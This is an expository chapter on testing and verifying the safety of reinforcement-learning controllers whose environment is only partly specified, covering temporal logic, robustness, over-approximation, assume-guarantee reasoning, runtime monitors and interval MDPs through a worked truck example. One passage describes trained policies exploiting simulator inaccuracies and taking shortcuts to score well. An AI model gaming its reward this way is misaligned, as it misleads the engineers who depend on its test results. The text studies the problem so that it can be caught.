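# Testing the safety of learned agents when their environment is only partly specified

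## Learned controllers, temporal safety properties and the gaps in an environment's specification

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that chooses a machine's actions and is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score. Such policies have guided four-legged robots over difficult terrain and beaten human champions at drone racing. Their developers trained them in simulators, where a crash does no damage and thousands of copies of a robot can run at once.

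To show that a controller is safe, engineers have to describe its environment, which is everything the controller acts on or responds to, including the physics of the machine, the sensors, and the people and vehicles nearby. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) presents formal verification, the mathematical checking of a system against a requirement, as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The procedure determines whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, typically produces a counterexample, which is one run in which the property fails. Engineers can draw a clear line between a computer chip or device driver and its environment, but they can seldom do this for a car or a warehouse robot, and their model of its environment covers only part of what the real environment can do.

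### The closed loop and its traces

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, the controller picks an action from the measurement, and the action changes the state, which the sensors then measure again. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop with two functions: the transition dynamics, which give the next state from the present state and the action, and the observation model, which gives the measurement from the state. If the sensors deliver the full state without noise, the description reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action in each state leads to next states with fixed probabilities.

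A trace is the record of one run through the loop, alternating between states and the actions taken in them. Some papers include the measurements too. Safety depends on the whole trace because trouble can build up over many steps, none of which looks wrong alone. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. A checker can prove, without a model of the environment, that the network never chooses "forward" there for any sensor reading within a small noise range. A controller that passes such checks at every step may still crash after a long run, since small errors compound. Its actions also determine which states it meets next, so one error can carry it into states that training hardly covered. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the closed loop also amplifies mismatches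 between simulator and reality, whatever their source.

### A truck on a line

The example of a truck on a short track is small enough to calculate by hand. The truck has speed v and d cells left before the end of the track. At each step it accelerates, holds its speed or brakes, which changes its speed by +1, 0 or −1, and then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. Braking may fail, in which case the truck moves forward at its old speed. A state with d below 0 is unsafe because the truck has run off the end.

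The controller under test accelerates when v = 2 and d = 8, and then brakes until the truck stops. With perfect brakes the trace looks like this:

| Step | Action just taken | v | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | accelerate | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | brake | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | brake | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | brake | 0 | 2 |

Once it starts braking, the truck travels 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells. It had 5 available, so it stops with 2 to spare and the run is safe. In general, stopping from speed v with perfect brakes takes v(v − 1)/2 cells.

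The truck is a simplified version of one in a benchmark that Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) built for testing neural controllers, described in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. Their truck also picks up and drops packages, may lose a package while moving, and can fail to accelerate as well as to brake. The safety condition forbids driving past either end. They trained several networks for each version of the task and kept the best-performing unsafe one, so that the tests had unsafe behaviour to find.

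### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Leslie Lamport divided requirements on the behaviour of programs into two informal classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recounts how Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the division exact by asking what one can determine from a finite piece of a trace.

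Here, a property is a set L of acceptable infinite traces. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, defines L as a safety property if every trace outside L has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in L. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix. For the truck, any record that reaches d = −1 is a bad prefix for the property "the truck never runs off the end".

A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. "The truck eventually stops" is a liveness property. However long the truck has been rolling, it may still stop, so no finite recording can show a violation. "The truck stops within four steps" is a safety property because it sets a deadline, and a truck still moving after step four has permanently violated the property.

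Many requirements mix the two classes. "The truck stays on the line until it stops" combines a safety part (it does not leave the line before stopping) with a liveness part (it does stop), and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. Testers favour the safety part because any violation of it can be seen in a finite recording. A recording without a violation shows only that one trace was safe until the recording ended.

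### Temporal logic and robustness

Temporal logics give such requirements a notation that a program can check. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for computer programs in 1977. It describes sequences of discrete steps with operators such as □ ("always", also written G) and ◇ ("eventually", also written F). The truck's safety property in LTL is

$$\Box\,(d \ge 0).$$

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and conditions on real-valued quantities. The requirement that the truck comes to rest within four steps becomes

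$$\Diamond_{[0,4]}\,(v < 1).$$

Both logics return true or false, and a tester often wants to know how close a run came to failing. Robustness supplies a number for that. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed graded values of this sort for a related logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, took up the same problem for real-valued signals. The calculation starts from the simple conditions. The condition d ≥ 0 has robustness d, and v < 1 has robustness 1 − v. "Always" then takes the worst value in its time window and "eventually" takes the best:

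$$\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\,t')$$

$$\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\,t')$$

The remaining rules follow the same pattern. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller value. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) lists these rules in full.

In the trace above, d runs through 8, 5, 3, 2, 2. Its smallest value is 2, so the safety property has robustness 2 over these steps. For the stopping requirement, 1 − v runs through −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, and its largest value is 1. If the deadline were two steps instead of four, the largest value would be −1, and the trace would violate the requirement because this value is negative.

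*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) interprets robustness as an approximate signed distance, meaning how far the signal can shift before the verdict changes. For example, if the truck's distance sensor always reads two cells too many, the controller receives the same readings as before and takes the same actions, but the true distances are 6, 3, 1, 0, 0, and the truck stops exactly at the end of the line. With an error of three cells, it runs off the end.

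When robustness is exactly 0, its sign does not show whether the run satisfies the property, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) notes. The tester then has to return to the true-or-false definition, under which a truck at d = 0 is safe. Margins in different units are also not comparable, so taking the smaller of a margin of 2 in cells and a margin of 1 in speed means little unless the tester has first scaled the units. Within these limits, robustness is useful well beyond scoring single runs, because falsification, the search for a violating trace, can steer towards runs where it is low.

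### Five kinds of gap

All these calculations took the truck's behaviour as given, but a real specification leaves things out. *Physical AI* advises engineers to identify a gap before they change anything, because different gaps need different remedies.

A specification may not list every outcome of an action. The truck's manual, for example, may state that a brake command lowers the speed by one without stating whether anything else can happen. A tester who suspects that braking can fail may write down both outcomes: from v = 3, d = 5, a brake command leads to either v = 2, d = 3 or v = 3, d = 2. A model that lists possible outcomes without giving them probabilities is called nondeterministic, and its quality depends on whether the tester has listed the right outcomes.

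A specification may list every possible outcome without giving the probabilities. Brakes that fail once in ten attempts have the same two possible outcomes as brakes that fail once in ten thousand. A single failure rate also doesn't capture dependence between failures, such as a brake that has just overheated being more likely to fail again. Jain and colleagues describe a nondeterministic system as an MDP with unspecified probabilities.

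Unknown dynamics and perception errors are harder to list because their possible values form a continuum. On a wet track, a brake command might lower the speed by 0.7 or by 0.4. Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue many such effects. A motor's torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. Simulators rarely model this, so a controller can have less force available than it had in training, and at the limit of the machine's performance, where force matters most. Motors also respond with a lag that many simulators leave out. Sensor noise varies with the state and is correlated over time, while many simulators add simple random noise of constant strength. The problem is worse when the sensor contains a neural network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that learned perception depends on the environment in complex ways,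 which rules out some existing proof techniques. Its own safety argument assumes that some perfect pair of observer and controller exists for the system.

Other agents add a further difficulty because they respond to the controller. Suppose a second truck stands at the end of the line and its driver backs up whenever the first truck approaches. Then d shrinks by more than the first truck's own speed, by an amount that depends on how the driver interprets the approach. Seshia and colleagues discuss several ways to model human drivers, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. The model's accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on which features the designer included. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually give people only predefined motions and basic reactions, which a controller can learn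 to exploit.

Finally, some hazards are never listed. Suppose the track slopes slightly, so that a truck at rest starts rolling again. The model has variables for speed and distance but not for slope, so it misses this effect however carefully it describes the brakes. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would need. Some unlisted effects come from well-meant additions. Laboratories often put virtual walls around a real robot to stop it at a boundary but leave them out of the simulator, so the controller first encounters them on the hardware.

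A tester can work on the other four gaps by extending a list, estimating a rate, bounding an error or observing a driver. An unlisted hazard gives the tester nothing to work on until it has happened or somebody has thought of it, and formal methods help least with this gap.

### Safe for every allowed behaviour, or safe with high probability

A safety result for an incomplete model can be non-probabilistic or probabilistic. Nenzi (2020), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, gathers everything uncertain (starting states, parameters, noise) into an input u that ranges over a set U. Verification proves that the property holds for every u in U, while falsification looks for a single u that violates it. Neither task uses probabilities, whereas a probabilistic result quantifies how often the property fails.

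The difference shows in how each method works backwards from the unsafe states. Jain and colleagues give a state the value 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if the run has ended safely. Any other state takes the largest value among the possible successors of the controller's action:

$$V(s) = \max_{s' \in T(s,\,\pi(s))} V(s')$$

Here π(s) is the action that the controller chooses in state s, and T is the list of states to which it can lead. One bad successor is enough to make V equal to 1. In an MDP the average replaces the maximum, with each successor weighted by its probability P:

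$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\,\pi(s))\; p(s')$$

The result p(s) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

Suppose the truck starts at v = 1 with d = 3, and the controller brakes until the truck stops. Each failed attempt to brake moves the truck forward one cell, so four failures in a row take it off the end. If the model allows any number of failures, the truck is unsafe (V = 1). If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, the truck runs off the end with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

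The worst-case verdict needs no failure rate, but it would be the same for a truck with 300 cells left, since 301 failures in a row are also possible in principle. It becomes informative only with an assumption about the environment, such as "at most three failures per run", under which the truck at d = 3 is safe. The probabilistic verdict distinguishes 3 cells from 300, but it depends heavily on failures being independent. If a brake that fails once stays broken, the probability of running off is 0.1, a thousand times higher, even though the first attempt fails as often as before.

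"With high probability" can also refer to the chance that the testing went wrong. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) deals with controllers that developers keep updating, and aims to guarantee that with high probability every deployed version is safe, however inaccurate the simulator. The guarantee rests on limiting how often the test on each update goes wrong. If the chance of passing an unsafe version is 0.005 at the first update and halves with each later one, the chances add up to no more than 0.01 over an unlimited number of updates. That 0.01 refers to mistaken approvals, whereas the truck's 1 in 10,000 refers to runs off the end. A report that a controller is "99 per cent safe" could mean either kind of probability, and the two call for different responses.

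### Why learning makes the gaps matter more

An incomplete model of the environment is a bigger problem for a learned controller than for a hand-written one, because the learned controller has usually been trained using that model before anyone uses the model for testing.

Suppose we train the truck in a simulator with perfect brakes and a reward for arriving early. Accelerating from v = 2 earns more reward whenever the truck can still stop afterwards, which requires 3 cells to accelerate and 3 to brake. The fastest controller therefore accelerates at d = 6 and stops at d = 0, with no margin. Keeping the margin that a cautious driver would leave takes time and earns no reward, so training removes it. The controller then passes every test in the same simulator.

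Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies and corner cases. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a case from indoor navigation in which policies took shortcuts through space that was not navigable. It also cites a finding that lower-fidelity simulation can improve navigation in the real world, so adding detail to the simulator does not always fix the problem.

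A learned controller can perform well on the real machine and still be unsafe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that, after the move from simulator to hardware, a robot arm may still place objects accurately but exceed its force limits, or still avoid collisions but lose the margin it needs to recover from a mistake.

The reward can also favour risk. According to Jain and colleagues, training usually maximises expected reward, with a bonus for reaching the goal and a large penalty for unsafe states. A penalty of 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 lowers the expected reward by only 0.1. A slightly faster route that carries this risk may raise it by more, in which case training that favours the route is working as designed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) concludes more generally that optimising a reward provides no formal guarantee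 about the resulting controller.

If a programmer had written the rule "accelerate only if v(v − 1)/2 cells will remain at the new speed v", a reviewer who knows about brakes would quickly notice that it makes no allowance for failure. A neural network stores the same policy as numerical weights, which a reviewer cannot read in the same way. Betten et al. (2025) note that extracting rules from such a network may take extensive analysis, and that there are too many possible states to try them all. Even deciding whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden action is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues explain, and the time that exact methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

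An answer to that question would cover only the network, but whether an action is dangerous depends on what the environment does next. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reviews recent methods that verify a controller while it learns, and finds that they assume an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, require fully known dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems.

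## Replacing what is unknown with every behaviour it might have

The nondeterministic model of the truck allows both outcomes of every brake command, and a verdict of "safe" has to hold for both. Other unknown parts of the environment can be modelled the same way. If a sensor's error is unknown, the model lets it return any reading within some range. If a driver is unpredictable, the model lets the driver make any move the road allows.

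An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour of the real environment, and possibly others. Seshia and colleagues describe using these models as normal practice in the classic successes of formal verification, such as verifying device drivers and the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent.

### Why a proof carries over and a failure may not

Let T(s, a) be the set of states to which action a can really lead from state s, and let T̂(s, a) be the set that the model lists. The model is an over-approximation if it includes every real starting state and if, for all s and a,

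$$T(s,a) \subseteq \hat{T}(s,a).$$

We can show by induction that every finite real trace of a controller π is also a trace of the model. The starting state is in the model. If the first k states form a trace of the model and s is the k-th state, the next real state belongs to T(s, π(s)) and therefore to T̂(s, π(s)), so the first k + 1 states also form a trace of the model. Since every violation of a safety property appears in a finite trace, a controller that is safe in the model is safe in reality.

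A controller that fails in an over-approximation may still be safe in the real environment. The failure is spurious if the violating trace uses an outcome that is in T̂ but not in T, because the real environment can never produce that trace.

The proof depends on T̂ containing every outcome in T. If the track slopes and a stopped truck can start rolling, T contains an outcome that T̂ lacks. The induction then covers the trace only up to the moment when the truck rolls.

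Many abstractions also merge similar states into groups. The same argument applies if the model has a move from group A to group B whenever some real state in A can lead to some real state in B.

### How much room the truck needs

If the model allows every brake command to fail, every moving state is unsafe, no matter how many cells are left. The model therefore classifies both careful and reckless controllers as unsafe.

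Now suppose that the brakes never fail twice running. On the way down from speed v, the truck then suffers at most one failure at each speed k, and that failure costs k extra cells. Adding these to the distance for perfect brakes gives the worst case:

$$\frac{v(v-1)}{2} + \bigl(v + (v-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \frac{v(v-1)}{2} + \frac{v(v+1)}{2} = v^2$$

| Speed v | Cells to stop, perfect brakes | Cells to stop, never two failures running |
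|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |

The controller under test reaches speed 3 with 5 cells left, so it is unsafe under this assumption. In the worst trace, the distance runs through 5, 2, 0, −2, −3, −4, −4. A controller that brakes immediately at v = 2 and d = 8 needs at most 4 cells and is safe. The assumption therefore makes the model precise enough to distinguish the safe controller from the unsafe one. It also restricts speed, since a controller may now accelerate from 2 to 3 only with at least 12 cells left (3 to accelerate and 9 to stop), whereas perfect brakes would require 6.

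### Exploring a fixed network against the model

For the truck, a program can list the reachable states. It begins with the starting states, runs the network on each to get the action, adds every outcome the model allows, and repeats until it finds an unsafe state or no new states. Because the policy is fixed, the program follows only one action per state, and all the branching comes from the environment.

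Checking every state individually quickly becomes impractical, since ten variables with ten values each already give ten billion states. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann point out in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that neural networks compound this difficulty, because even a single decision is hard to analyse. Their method groups together states that satisfy the same predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "d ≥ 3". For each pair of groups, a solver then checks whether there is a state in the first group where the network chooses an action that can lead to the second.

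Each such question involves one copy of the network. The neurons in these networks output either their input or zero, so each one adds a case split. Bounded model checking, an older technique, looks for an unsafe trace of a given length and needs a copy of the network for every step. Using only one copy means fewer case splits but more spurious failures, because the grouping now causes some too.

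For the truck with perfect brakes, suppose that one group holds all states with v = 3 and d between 0 and 5. The grouped model then contains an unsafe path, because the group includes d = 2, from which the truck cannot stop in time, even though the real truck reaches speed 3 only at d = 5. Splitting the group can remove this path, and Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the splitting in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts without predicates and searches for a path from a starting state to an unsafe one. If there is none, the policy is safe. Otherwise the program tries to retrace the path with actual states. This fails if the environment cannot make those moves in sequence or if the network would choose a different action at some step. In either case, the program adds predicates that rule out the false path and searches again.

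When the environment cannot follow a path, the method finds new conditions by working backwards from the unsafe condition. In the truck example, it would add d ≥ 0 at speed 1, d ≥ 1 at speed 2 and d ≥ 3 at speed 3, which are the stopping distances for perfect brakes. Each round separates states that were previously grouped together, so the loop must end if there are finitely many states.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the program on 27 policies for planning problems such as stacking blocks, sliding tiles and driving a truck over a bridge of limited capacity. Moving a block or tile could fail with some probability. As in the truck model, they dropped the probabilities and treated success and failure simply as possible outcomes. The program proved 14 policies safe, found unsafe traces for 6, and reached the 12-hour limit on the other 7. An established general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, proved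 none of them safe, although it found some of the unsafe traces faster.

Running time rises steeply with the number of blocks and the size of the network. For the simpler version of the block problem and a network with 16 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, a proof took 9 seconds with four blocks, 255 seconds with six, and about eight hours with eight. With 64 neurons per layer, four blocks took 82 seconds, six took 5,934, and eight exceeded the limit. Adding predicates does not always help, because it makes the groups smaller and each question about the network faster to answer, but it also greatly increases the number of groups. The program reached its practical limit at around 80 predicates, and its networks were tiny by current standards.

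*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), extends the method to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) had listed three obstacles to using the earlier version: the tester needs the network's weights, a formal model of the problem, and predicates chosen by hand. Automatic refinement removed the need to choose predicates by hand. The tester still needs a formal model, which is the hardest of the three requirements to meet when the environment is only partly specified.

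### The weakest assumption

The assumption that the brakes never fail twice in a row was a guess. A tester can also run the calculation in reverse to find which brake behaviours this controller can tolerate.

Assume-guarantee reasoning provides the framework. It splits the closed loop into a part M₁ that engineers can model and a part M₂ that they cannot. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The simplest rule then has two premises above the line and a conclusion below it:

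$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \,\|\, M_2, P\rangle}$$

If M₁ is safe whenever A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A, then the two together are safe. For the truck, M₁ consists of the controller, the track and the rules of motion, and M₂ is the brakes.

Many assumptions make the left-hand premise true, including the useless one that the brakes never fail. The weakest assumption excludes no behaviour unnecessarily, so M₂ satisfies it exactly when the complete system is safe.

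For the controller under test it takes one line to find. With perfect brakes the truck stops with 2 cells to spare, and a failure at speed k uses up k of them. If f₃, f₂ and f₁ count the failures at each speed, the run is safe exactly when

$$3f_3 + 2f_2 + f_1 \le 2.$$

So no failures can occur at speed 3, and the number of failures at speed 1 plus twice the number at speed 2 cannot exceed 2. A run can therefore have no failures, one or two at speed 1, or one at speed 2.

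"Never two failures running" neither implies this condition nor follows from it. It allows a failure at speed 3, which the controller cannot tolerate, and forbids two successive failures at speed 1, which are harmless here. The weakest assumption also helps the engineer find the critical step, which is the first brake command after accelerating. The controller that brakes immediately at v = 2 and d = 8 needs only 2f₂ + f₁ ≤ 7, which is far easier to meet.

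### Neural perception on a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, computed such an assumption for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, uses a camera picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A small set of fixed rules then steers the plane left, right or straight on. The learned part here is a sensor, so it belongs to the environment. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

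The coarsest version of their model divides distance and heading into three bands each, so the network has nine possible outputs. They first assumed perfect estimates and found no violation, which showed that the steering rules were sound by themselves. Then they let the network return any of the nine estimates at any time, however wrong. Their algorithm derives the weakest assumption in five steps:

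1. Combine the model of the steering rules and the plane's motion (M₁) with an error state that a run enters when it violates the property. Hide all events except those through which M₁ and the perception system interact, which are the plane's true positions and the network's estimates.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a run can get from some state to the error without another estimate in between, that state becomes an error too, because no later estimate could prevent the violation.
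3. Merge the states that one and the same sequence of visible events can reach. If any of the merged states is an error, treat the whole set as an error.
4. Send every sequence that M₁ can never produce to an extra state without restrictions, so that the assumption does not forbid anything irrelevant.
5. Delete the error state and all transitions into it. What remains is an automaton that accepts exactly the permitted sequences.

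The result shows which of the network's errors are acceptable. Suppose the plane is more than 2.7 metres right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. Three of the nine estimates are then acceptable: the correct one, one with the wrong distance and one with the wrong heading. All three make the rules steer the plane left. The project's industrial partner uses conditions like these to work out requirements for the network.

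The right-hand premise of the rule is still unproven, since nobody can prove that a 24-layer network will satisfy the assumption for every picture a camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used the assumption as a runtime monitor, a program that follows the estimates during operation and aborts the run at the first forbidden one. The plane has no direct access to its true position, so they ran the algorithm again with only the estimates visible. Hiding more events generally makes an assumption stricter and sometimes leaves none at all, but here the algorithm found one with 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of rules and motion. With 101 distance bands, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds.

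The monitor has only 7 states, one for each position the plane can occupy without an error. In the model, the plane's next position depends only on its present position and the steering command. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can calculate where the plane is from its starting position and all the estimates. This is dead reckoning, and a gust of wind or a slippery patch would make the calculation wrong without triggering an alarm. The guarantee therefore holds however bad the perception is, but only if the model of the motion is exact.

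To see how often the monitor would intervene, they estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 pictures and used them in a probabilistic model checker. The error rates were high. When the plane was in one of the outer distance bands, the network had a 68 per cent chance in the model of reporting the middle one. The checker confirmed that the monitored system never violated either property, but also showed that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The model ends the run at an abort, whereas a plane on a real taxiway would still be moving, and its safety would depend on whatever takes over.

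### Assumptions that the environment can keep and the machine can watch

Some assumptions make a proof trivial, such as assuming that d never falls below 0, which makes the truck safe by definition. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) excludes such cases by requiring that an assumption constrain only the environment, so that some environment can satisfy it whatever the controller does. "d never falls below 0" fails this requirement because no brakes can guarantee it if the controller never stops accelerating. An assumption that would qualify is "the brakes never fail twice in a row", since perfect brakes would satisfy it under any controller. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) makes this requirement part of the definition of an environment assumption.

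An assumption can meet the requirement and still be a bad one. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a device that must eventually grant every request but must not issue a grant directly after a "cancel" signal. An environment that sends "cancel" forever makes the task impossible. Assuming that "cancel" never arrives solves the problem, but a device designed under that assumption could ignore the signal. They found several less restrictive assumptions and show that in some situations no unique weakest one exists. This difficulty did not arise for the truck and the taxiing plane because their controllers were fixed in advance, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues were choosing an assumption for a device that nobody had built yet.

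Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, adds two requirements. The machine must be able to check the assumption efficiently while it runs, using only its own state, sensor readings and outputs. And if the assumption fails before an accident, it should fail early enough for the machine to react. The proposal addresses environments in which designers do not know how other agents behave, or even which agents are present. Designers analyse the machine and its sensors, which they do know, and derive the conditions under which the machine is safe.

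Seshia's example is a self-driving car that travels at 20 metres per second past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which may pull out. He assumes a braking distance of 40 metres and a stopping time of 2 seconds. Only the two nearest cars, A and B, can get in the way within that distance. The derived assumption is that A moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and B at less than 0.5, and the car re-evaluates it every few milliseconds. This assumption is easy to monitor, but the braking distance and stopping time behind it are inconsistent. A car that brakes at a constant rate from 20 metres per second over 40 metres takes 4 seconds to stop, and repeating the calculation with that time would halve the limit for B. Mistakes in a model carry over to the assumptions derived from it, so a monitor would enforce the wrong limit.

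Seshia prefers an algorithm to such hand calculations, and describes one for problems with a modest number of discrete states. It builds a graph of all the ways the environment can force a violation, then finds a minimum-weight set of transitions to forbid. It considers only transitions at least T steps before any violation, so that the machine gets T steps of warning. He demonstrates the algorithm on a car that must keep another car in view, and acknowledges that the graph becomes unmanageable for large problems and that the sensor model is very simple.

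Finding the weakest assumption conflicts with giving early warning. The truck's weakest assumption breaks when a brake command fails at speed 3, which leaves v = 3 and d = 2. Stopping from there takes 3 cells even with perfect brakes, so the alarm comes when the accident is already certain. A useful monitor has to check a stricter assumption that fails sooner, perhaps a limit on brake temperature. The section "Runtime monitors that watch the environment model" covers how such monitors work in practice.

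### Models that condemn everything and assumptions that may be false

Seshia and colleagues doubt that over-approximation can work for a car in city traffic. They expect it to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would become "useless in practice", even if engineers knew all the relevant variables. The truck with brakes that may always fail supports their view, as does a case from the space industry. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) examines the software that controls a small satellite's orientation. One requirement limits the torque on a reaction wheel when the satellite already points in the right direction. The software failed this requirement when checked against arbitrary inputs but met it under the engineers' condition on the satellite's rotation and the wheels' momentum, so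 its algorithm contained no fault.

The usual answer to the objection is refinement, which can mean two different operations. When Vinzent and colleagues split a group of states, they remove only paths that their own detailed model already excludes. This takes more computing time, but the proof remains as good as that model. When a tester replaces "the brakes may always fail" with "the brakes never fail twice in a row", the new model may exclude behaviour that the real brakes show. This removes spurious failures but may also remove genuine ones, and only evidence from the real brakes can distinguish them.

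Data can provide some of that evidence. In *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen et al. (2019) learn a bound on the environment's behaviour from recordings, including real human driving during lane changes. The bound is meant to contain that behaviour with high probability. If the controller fails under the bound, they use the counterexamples to refine it. A controller that then passes is safe against drivers who stay within the bound, but this result does not cover the rare drivers outside it, who are the kind that cause trouble. When failure rates are unknown, a tester can use data to estimate a range for each probability, which leads to the interval MDPs of the next section.

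Gaaloul and colleagues ran into a further trade-off between describing the environment well and proving the software safe. Their program runs tests, learns from the passes and failures which inputs are acceptable, and uses a model checker to try to prove that the software is safe under the resulting condition. For the satellite, the conditions closest to the one the engineers had written were too complicated for the checker to confirm. It could prove simpler conditions in about six hours, but these excluded more inputs than necessary.

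Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied how researchers state their assumptions. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime safety published between 2014 and 2024. In their scheme, if a model has a property and the assumption holds for a particular real machine in its environment, then the machine has the property too. They accept only assumptions that could be either true or false, which rules out phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably".

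More than half of the labels Li and colleagues assigned (53.8 per cent) concerned the model itself, such as its structure or accuracy. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5 per cent, and explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even in papers whose systems contained them. These figures measure only what papers state, so a low share may mean that a condition is unimportant or that few papers mention it. For perception the second explanation is more plausible, since a missed obstacle can defeat almost any safety argument. One of the better examples Li and colleagues cite is a proof that assumes at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. "Never two failures running" has the same form, with k = 1 and m = 2, and a tester could disprove it using a log of brake commands.

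Suppose the log refutes the engineers' assumption after they have installed a new controller, under which the truck always has 9 cells left when it reaches speed 3. The proof no longer applies, but some runs are still safe. The truck has 6 cells to spare, so its weakest assumption is 3f₃ + 2f₂ + f₁ ≤ 6. Two failures in a row at speed 3 break the engineers' assumption, but the truck stays on the line if the brakes work from then on. A third failure at any speed takes it off the end.

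## Estimating an abstract environment from data

A tester can use a log of brake commands to refute an assumption such as "never two failures running". The tester can also use it to estimate a range for the failure rate, which is enough to calculate a probability of the truck running off the end. Suppose engineers have recorded 100 brake commands, of which four failed. The observed failure rate is 4 per cent, but brakes that fail 2 or 8 per cent of the time could easily have produced the same log. A model that includes only the 4 per cent estimate leaves out this uncertainty and may make the truck look safer than it is.

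A Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, takes the uncertainty into account. At 95 per cent confidence, its lower end is the failure rate at which four or more failures in 100 commands would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would have that probability. The resulting interval is 0.011 to 0.099. If the engineers collected many such logs and calculated an interval from each, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. If none of the 100 commands had failed, the simple estimate would be zero and the model would have perfect brakes, but the interval would run from 0 to 0.036, which allows for failures that have not happened yet.

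Most models need many intervals, and any of them may miss the true value. With 20 intervals at 95 per cent each, the chances of a miss could add up to 1, which leaves no joint guarantee. To be 95 per cent sure of all 20, the tester has to limit each one's chance of a miss to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A model with more states therefore has wider intervals, because each interval needs more confidence and each state has fewer recordings.

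### Interval MDPs and the worst case

An interval MDP is an MDP with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of a single number. For a state s and an action a, let Γ(s, a) be the set of all probability distributions over the next state that respect the bounds. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys these models as part of a wider family, robust MDPs, in which the set of allowed probabilities can have other shapes. It describes the analysis as a game in which the controller picks an action, and then an opponent called nature picks the worst distribution in Γ(s, a).

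For the probability of a violation, the recursion is

$$\bar p(s) = \min_{a}\; \max_{P \in \Gamma(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\bar p(s'),$$

where unsafe states again have the value 1 and safely ended runs the value 0. The minimum over actions is for engineers who are still designing a controller. A tester has a fixed controller π, so the minimum disappears and a becomes π(s). Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the best case. If the model has loops, a program repeats the calculation until the values settle.

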